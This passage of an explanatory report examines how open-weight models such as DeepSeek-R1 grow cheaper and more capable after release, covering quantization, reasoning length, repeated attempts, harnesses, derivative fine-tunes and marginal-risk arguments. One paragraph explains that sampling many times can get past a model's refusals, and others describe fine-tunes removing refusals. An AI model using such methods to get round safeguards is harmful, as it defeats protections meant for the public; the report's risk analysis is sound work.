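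Much larger gains are usually measured from a very poor starting point. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* reports a 110-fold gain in 26 days on AMD's chip, but the first measurement came from an 8-bit build that barely worked and gave each user 2.4 tokens a second. From 2 to 21 May, with the same 4-bit weights and the same speed per user, output rose 11- to 14-fold. That is still a large gain, but the chip remained about five times slower than a B200, which has the same memory bandwidth, and SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to software.

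New models on new chips can therefore become much cheaper to run within weeks of release, so a cost measured on release day can be badly out of date a month later. The cost of running an established model on an established chip may hardly fall.

### Letting a model reason for longer

A model does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token, so it can do more calculation on a hard question only by generating more tokens. Writing out the steps lets it use intermediate results and sometimes detect mistakes. Developers now train many models to do this, and the user can often choose how long the model reasons.

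The benefit of more reasoning depends on the task. Moving gpt-oss-120b from its low to its high reasoning setting raised its AIME score by 42 points. According to OpenAI's model card, its score on GPQA Diamond rose less, from 67.1% to 80.1%. Those science questions depend more on specialist knowledge, and more reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

Faster software makes long reasoning more practical. A 20,000-token answer takes more than five minutes at 62 tokens a second, but 90 seconds at 222.

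### Making many attempts

A user can also run a model many times on the same task and keep the best result. By the pass@k formula from the section on adding abilities by fine-tuning, a model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Running the attempts in a batch takes less time than running them separately, because they all share a prompt and can share each fetch of the weights.

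In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open-weight model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, 250 attempts at each of 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which used two leading hosted models, solved 43% with one attempt.

The pass@k formula applies to each problem separately, not to the average success rate. With a 15.9% chance per attempt on every problem, the model would have solved more than 99% of them within 30 attempts. It evidently had a fair chance on some problems and almost none on the rest.

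Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved, c, often rises with the number of attempts, k, roughly as follows:

c ≈ e^(−u × k^(−v))

Here u and v are constants that depend on the model and the task. A curve through the two SWE-bench results has u = 1.84 and v = 0.21. It predicts about 65% for 1,000 attempts, only nine percentage points more than for 250.

Making a few extra attempts can save money. At 2024 prices and with the same harness, five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for about $11, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. But 250 attempts with the DeepSeek model would cost about $1.80 per problem, ten times the price of a single attempt with Claude.

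### Finding the right answer

A correct attempt is useful only if someone can recognise it. Software can run tests on a program, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof, but most questions have no such check. When Brown and colleagues gave the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 a set of mathematics problems, the share with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts per problem to 98.4% with 10,000. When they used a majority vote or a model trained to score answers to choose one answer per problem, the largest gain from the extra attempts was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

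Voting fails when a model makes the same mistake repeatedly. If 20% of its attempts give the right answer and 30% give the same wrong answer, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

Some of the right answers are also lucky guesses. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the mathematics problems in one attempt and 57% within 10,000 attempts. No Pythia model solved any of the programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests. Repeated attempts help only with tasks that the model has some chance of solving.

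Even a good checker can accept mostly wrong answers when correct ones are rare. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If 2% of attempts are correct, about two thirds of the accepted answers are right, but if only 0.1% are correct, that share falls to about 9%. The SWE-bench result also relied on the benchmark's own tests, whereas a programmer with a new bug may first have to write a test that can identify the right fix.

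Newer models may be better at choosing between their own attempts. In the *KARL* experiments, the fine-tuned model matched Claude Opus 4.6 by combining ten attempts at each question. The tasks were search and report writing, which are much harder to check automatically than code.

Repeated attempts can also get past refusals. If a model complies with a harmful request 2% of the time, someone who asks it 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one compliant answer. A provider might notice the repeated requests to a hosted model, but it cannot see requests to a downloaded copy.

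### Harnesses

A harness turns a model that only writes text into one that can act on a computer. A typical coding harness works like this:

1. It gives the model the task and a list of the commands it may use.
2. The model writes a command, for example to open a file or run a test.
3. The harness carries out the command and adds the result to the model's text.
4. These two steps repeat until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit.
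5. The harness checks the work and may start again, with notes on what went wrong.

The checks matter because mistakes accumulate over a long task. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each step right and can't recover from an error, it completes a 50-step task 8% of the time. A harness that corrects half of the errors raises this to 28%.

Tools alone can make a large difference. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss reports that giving gpt-oss-120b tools raised its AIME score at the low reasoning setting from 50.4% to 72.9%. OpenAI had already trained the model to use tools.

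An older model may get much less from a modern harness. If nobody trained it to use tools, it may write commands in the wrong format or ignore the results. It may also be unable to take in as much text as a task requires, which is why Brown and colleagues could not use the Llama 3 models for the software problems. Fine-tuning can teach an old model to use tools, but it changes the weights.

### Expressing gains as training compute

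A gain of ten points on a mathematics test and a gain of ten points on a programming test are hard to compare. To put such improvements on one scale, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation needed to train an unimproved model to the same score as the improved one. A gain of 5 means the technique helped as much as training with five times the computation. Because training many models is expensive, Davidson and colleagues usually looked for published cases in which a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it, which gives a minimum value for the gain.

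| Technique | Gain | Where measured | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 | Language understanding | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking the model to think step by step | over 9 | Many benchmarks | 10 times |
| A harness that plans, remembers and retries | over 10 | Programming | about 80 times |
| A trained verifier choosing among 100 attempts | over 26 | Mathematics | 200 times |

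The single number leaves out the cost of each answer, which is in the last column. A harness that helped as much as ten times the training also made each answer about 80 times as expensive. That is a poor bargain for a company with millions of users, but the extra cost hardly matters to someone who needs one answer.

The gains also depend heavily on the test. Davidson and colleagues put the gain from an early form of post-training at over 3,900 for following instructions, but found no gain on many language tests. They had little confidence in any single estimate because they relied on other people's experiments. They did not know how far the gains from several techniques would add up, or whether gains would grow or shrink in larger models.

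OpenAI's 2025 results for gpt-oss allow a more recent estimate by the same method. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, took almost ten times as much chip time to train as gpt-oss-20b. On AIME, the smaller model scored 91.7% at its high reasoning setting, while the larger scored 50.4% at its low setting. Longer reasoning therefore helped at least as much as roughly ten times the training on that test. With the same settings, the smaller model also led on GPQA Diamond, but more narrowly, by 71.5% to 67.1%. Both models were new and trained to reason at length, so an older model would probably gain less.

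## How the changes add up over a released model's life

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, and people have since compressed it, fine-tuned it, distilled it and sped it up. These changes made R1 much cheaper to run and changed which questions it would answer, but there is little evidence they made the original weights more capable. Open-weight models as a group have improved a lot since then, mostly because developers released new weights.

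### DeepSeek-R1 since January 2025

| Date | Change | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 with six distilled students | Students cost far less to run but have less ability |
| 27 January 2025 | Unsloth publishes builds of 131 to 212 GB | Lower cost |
| 18 February 2025 | Perplexity publishes R1 1776, a fine-tuned version | Different disposition |
| 17 April 2025 | Microsoft publishes MAI-DS-R1, another fine-tuned version | Different disposition |
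| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek publishes an updated R1 and a new student | More ability, in new files |
| April 2026 | NVIDIA reports 2.8 times the output per chip of six months earlier | Lower cost |

The first heavily compressed builds of DeepSeek R1 appeared a week after its release. Unsloth's *Run DeepSeek R1 Dynamic 1.58-bit* (2025) describes four, the smallest about a fifth of R1's original size. About 88% of R1's weights belong to its experts. Unsloth rounded most of these to roughly 1.5 bits each and kept the more sensitive parts at 4 to 6 bits. It had each build write a simple video game three times and scored the results on ten criteria. The 131 GB build scored 6.9 out of 10, while a 133 GB build that rounded every layer equally scored zero. A test on one game can distinguish a working model from a broken one, but it can't measure a modest loss of ability.

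Zhao, Shen and colleagues ran a fuller test for *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (2025), using nine benchmarks covering mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. They did not test the 131 GB build.

| Version | Approximate size (GB) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| R1 at 8 bits | 671 | 83.5 |
| R1 at 4 bits | 377 | 82.7 |
| R1, Unsloth's largest build | 212 | 82.6 |
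| Student with 32 billion weights, 16 bits | 66 | 77.8 |
| The same student at 4 bits | 20 | 77.9 |

Compression and distillation both let a model run on smaller hardware. Unsloth's 212 GB build kept 99% of R1's average score in about a third of the memory. The 4-bit student kept 93% in 3% of the memory, though it fell further behind on the hardest tests. Rounding hurts smaller students more. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reports that the student with 1.5 billion weights lost 1.4 points at 4 bits, and it classes 3 bits as risky for the students.

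Fine-tuning mainly changed which questions R1 would answer. The original model avoided many subjects that the Chinese government censors. The AI search company Perplexity trained a version to answer questions about them and released it on 18 February, according to TBPN Digest's *Perplexity open-sources r1-1776, a uncensored DeepSeek r1 variant* (2025). Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, reports that this version's mathematics and reasoning scores matched R1's. Hugging Face lists it among 285 fine-tuned versions of R1.

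*Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's version of R1 answered 99.3% of prompts on blocked subjects, 2.2 times as many as the original, so R1 must have answered about 45%. Microsoft's training data also included 110,000 examples about safety and when not to comply. Microsoft wanted the model to say more about politics while doing less harm, so describing a derivative simply as more or less restricted than its original makes little sense.

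The clearest gain in ability came from DeepSeek's own update in May, which did not improve the January files people already had. Unsloth had compressed the updated R1 to 185 GB by the next day, according to its *Run DeepSeek-R1-0528 Dynamic 1-bit GGUFs* (2025). DeepSeek also used the updated R1 to train a student with 8 billion weights. This student scored 61% on the science test GPQA Diamond, compared with 62% for the January student with 32 billion weights, according to figures collected by the research group Epoch AI. The newer student had a better teacher and a newer base model, Qwen3.

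### Why the gains cannot be multiplied

The gains from fine-tuning and from repeated attempts can't simply be multiplied. Suppose fine-tuning triples a model's success rate on a task, from 20% to 60%. Giving the original model ten attempts instead of one would raise its rate about 4.5 times, to 89%, if the attempts are independent and a checker can recognise success. Multiplying the two gains would give an impossible success rate of 268%. With ten attempts, the fine-tuned model would succeed almost every time, which is only 11 points better than the original model with ten attempts.

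The gains that Davidson and colleagues expressed as training compute can mislead in the same way. Multiplying the four minimum values in the previous section gives a factor of about 60,000, but the researchers measured these gains on different tasks, and some of the techniques do the same job. For example, R1 already writes out its reasoning, so asking it to think step by step probably helps it much less than it helped older models.

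Savings can overlap too. The 110-fold speed gain on AMD's chip includes a switch from an 8-bit build to a 4-bit one, so multiplying it by the saving from 4-bit weights would count that saving twice.

One change can also undo another. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) compared two copies of a smaller, Llama-based version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. The 8-bit copy refused questions on ten groups of politically sensitive topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, while the 16-bit copy refused none of them. Perplexity had evaluated the 16-bit copy during development but was serving the 8-bit one to customers. It had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

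Rounding to 8 bits usually does little harm, so the cause may be the particular 8-bit method used. That was probably also why the Llama model that DeepSeek itself distilled failed on the Finnish hospital records.

Finding the combined effect of several changes requires testing the model with all of them applied against the original release, on the same tasks and with the same budget per answer.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

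In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on one consumer graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind the best models of any kind. It made the estimate in three steps:

1. It calculated the largest model that would fit on a card at about 4 bits per weight, leaving roughly 9 GB for intermediate results and software. The limit was 28 billion weights for a 24 GB card and 40 billion for a 32 GB card.
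2. It collected benchmark scores for the best open-weight models within those limits, and for the best models overall.
3. It fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time and measured the average distance between the lines in months.

The lag was 6 to 7 months on three of the four measures Epoch AI used, and 12 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. These figures probably understate the lag somewhat. Epoch AI allowed for only about 8,000 tokens of text, but it notes that a reasoning model may write 20,000, which would take up about 16 GB. A 32 GB card would then have room for about 25 billion weights instead of 40 billion. Most of the scores also seem to come from unquantised models, so they leave out any loss from rounding.

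Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models of any size trailed the leading models by an average of four months, up from three months for January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it repeatedly resampled the data and counted the open-weight model as matching the leading model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. Under a stricter rule, which required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, the gap was six months. The choice of rule therefore changes the estimate by two months, compared with the one-month increase since the earlier period.

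*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures. It measures how far behind an open-weight model is by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

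Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind closed models when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November. Its score did not change over the next 29 days, but the gap grew to 93 days. The gap between open and closed models stays small only because developers keep releasing new open weights, so it doesn't measure how much an old model has improved.

The measured gap between open models and the frontier also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions developers can't train for. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap in hacking at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 (The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*).

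Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) see a clearer trend in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open-weight models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. R1's May update took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, and Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5. But three eras are few, and the result depends on which models and benchmarks they chose for each era. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their tests, yet they still prefer Fable 5 for their own work. They also ran each open-weight model with software from the time of its release, so their comparison leaves out any later gains from better software.

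### Models are growing faster than compression shrinks them

The strongest open-weight models have become much larger since R1. The figures come from Raschka, in *Percent Active Parameters per Token*.

| Model | Release | Total weights | Active weights per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
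| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

The number of weights quadrupled in 18 months, and compression did not offset the growth. Unsloth's smallest build of R1 is 131 GB, while its smallest build of Kimi K3 is 594 GB, 4.5 times as large. This is partly because DeepSeek published R1 at 8 bits, while most of K3 was already at 4 bits, which left less room for compression. Over roughly the same period, the memory of the best consumer graphics card rose only from 24 to 32 GB. Organisations that own or rent servers therefore remain the main users of the newest and strongest models.

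Smaller models have improved too. R1's May 2025 update scored 142.2 on Epoch AI's general index of ability. In August 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 with about a sixth as many weights, a difference well within the margin of error. By February 2026, a hosted Qwen model with 35 billion weights scored 144.9. Someone with a fixed amount of hardware can usually gain more by switching to a newer model than by improving an old one.

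### What one more release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the risk of releasing a model should be judged by what it adds to existing risks:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

The second term includes everything people can already do with web searches, hosted models and earlier open-weight models, as well as existing defences. If an email filter stops fraudulent messages however well they are written, a model that writes better ones adds little risk. Kapoor and colleagues found that research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, was not good enough to establish the marginal risk.

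For a single release decision, blocking a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already available. But small increases in risk can accumulate across releases, as Wallace and colleagues warned when they tested gpt-oss. If each release raises a novice's chance of carrying out some attack by one percentage point, and developers accept any increase below two points, every release passes, but after 20 releases the chance has risen by 20 points. Developers would catch this if they set a fixed limit on total risk or compared each new model with those available on a fixed date.

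A developer could correctly reply that withholding the twentieth model would leave the other 19 in circulation. This is a good reason for developers to agree on a common limit early instead of each judging its own release.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model that it could restrict or withdraw. If a developer releases weights because a hosted model is equally capable, the weights will still be available after the hosted model is withdrawn.

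Newer models usually overtake old ones, which weakens the argument that the changes add up over time. An attacker who needs one capable model will choose the best available, so a release that is worse than existing models in every relevant way adds almost nothing to what the attacker can do. Ordinary users also move on. OpenRouter's page *MAI DS R1* shows that no company had served Microsoft's version of R1 through that marketplace since 12 December 2025, less than eight months after its release. People can still run their own copies.

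But an old model's marginal risk falls only because newer models have raised the risk that would exist without it, so the total risk may not fall. The older model may remain the best choice for some purposes if the newer ones need too much hardware or their developers filtered out the relevant knowledge.

A model can also become more useful to an attacker even if neither it nor its rivals change. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. Each new fix can therefore give the same weights another target that no release-day assessment could have included.
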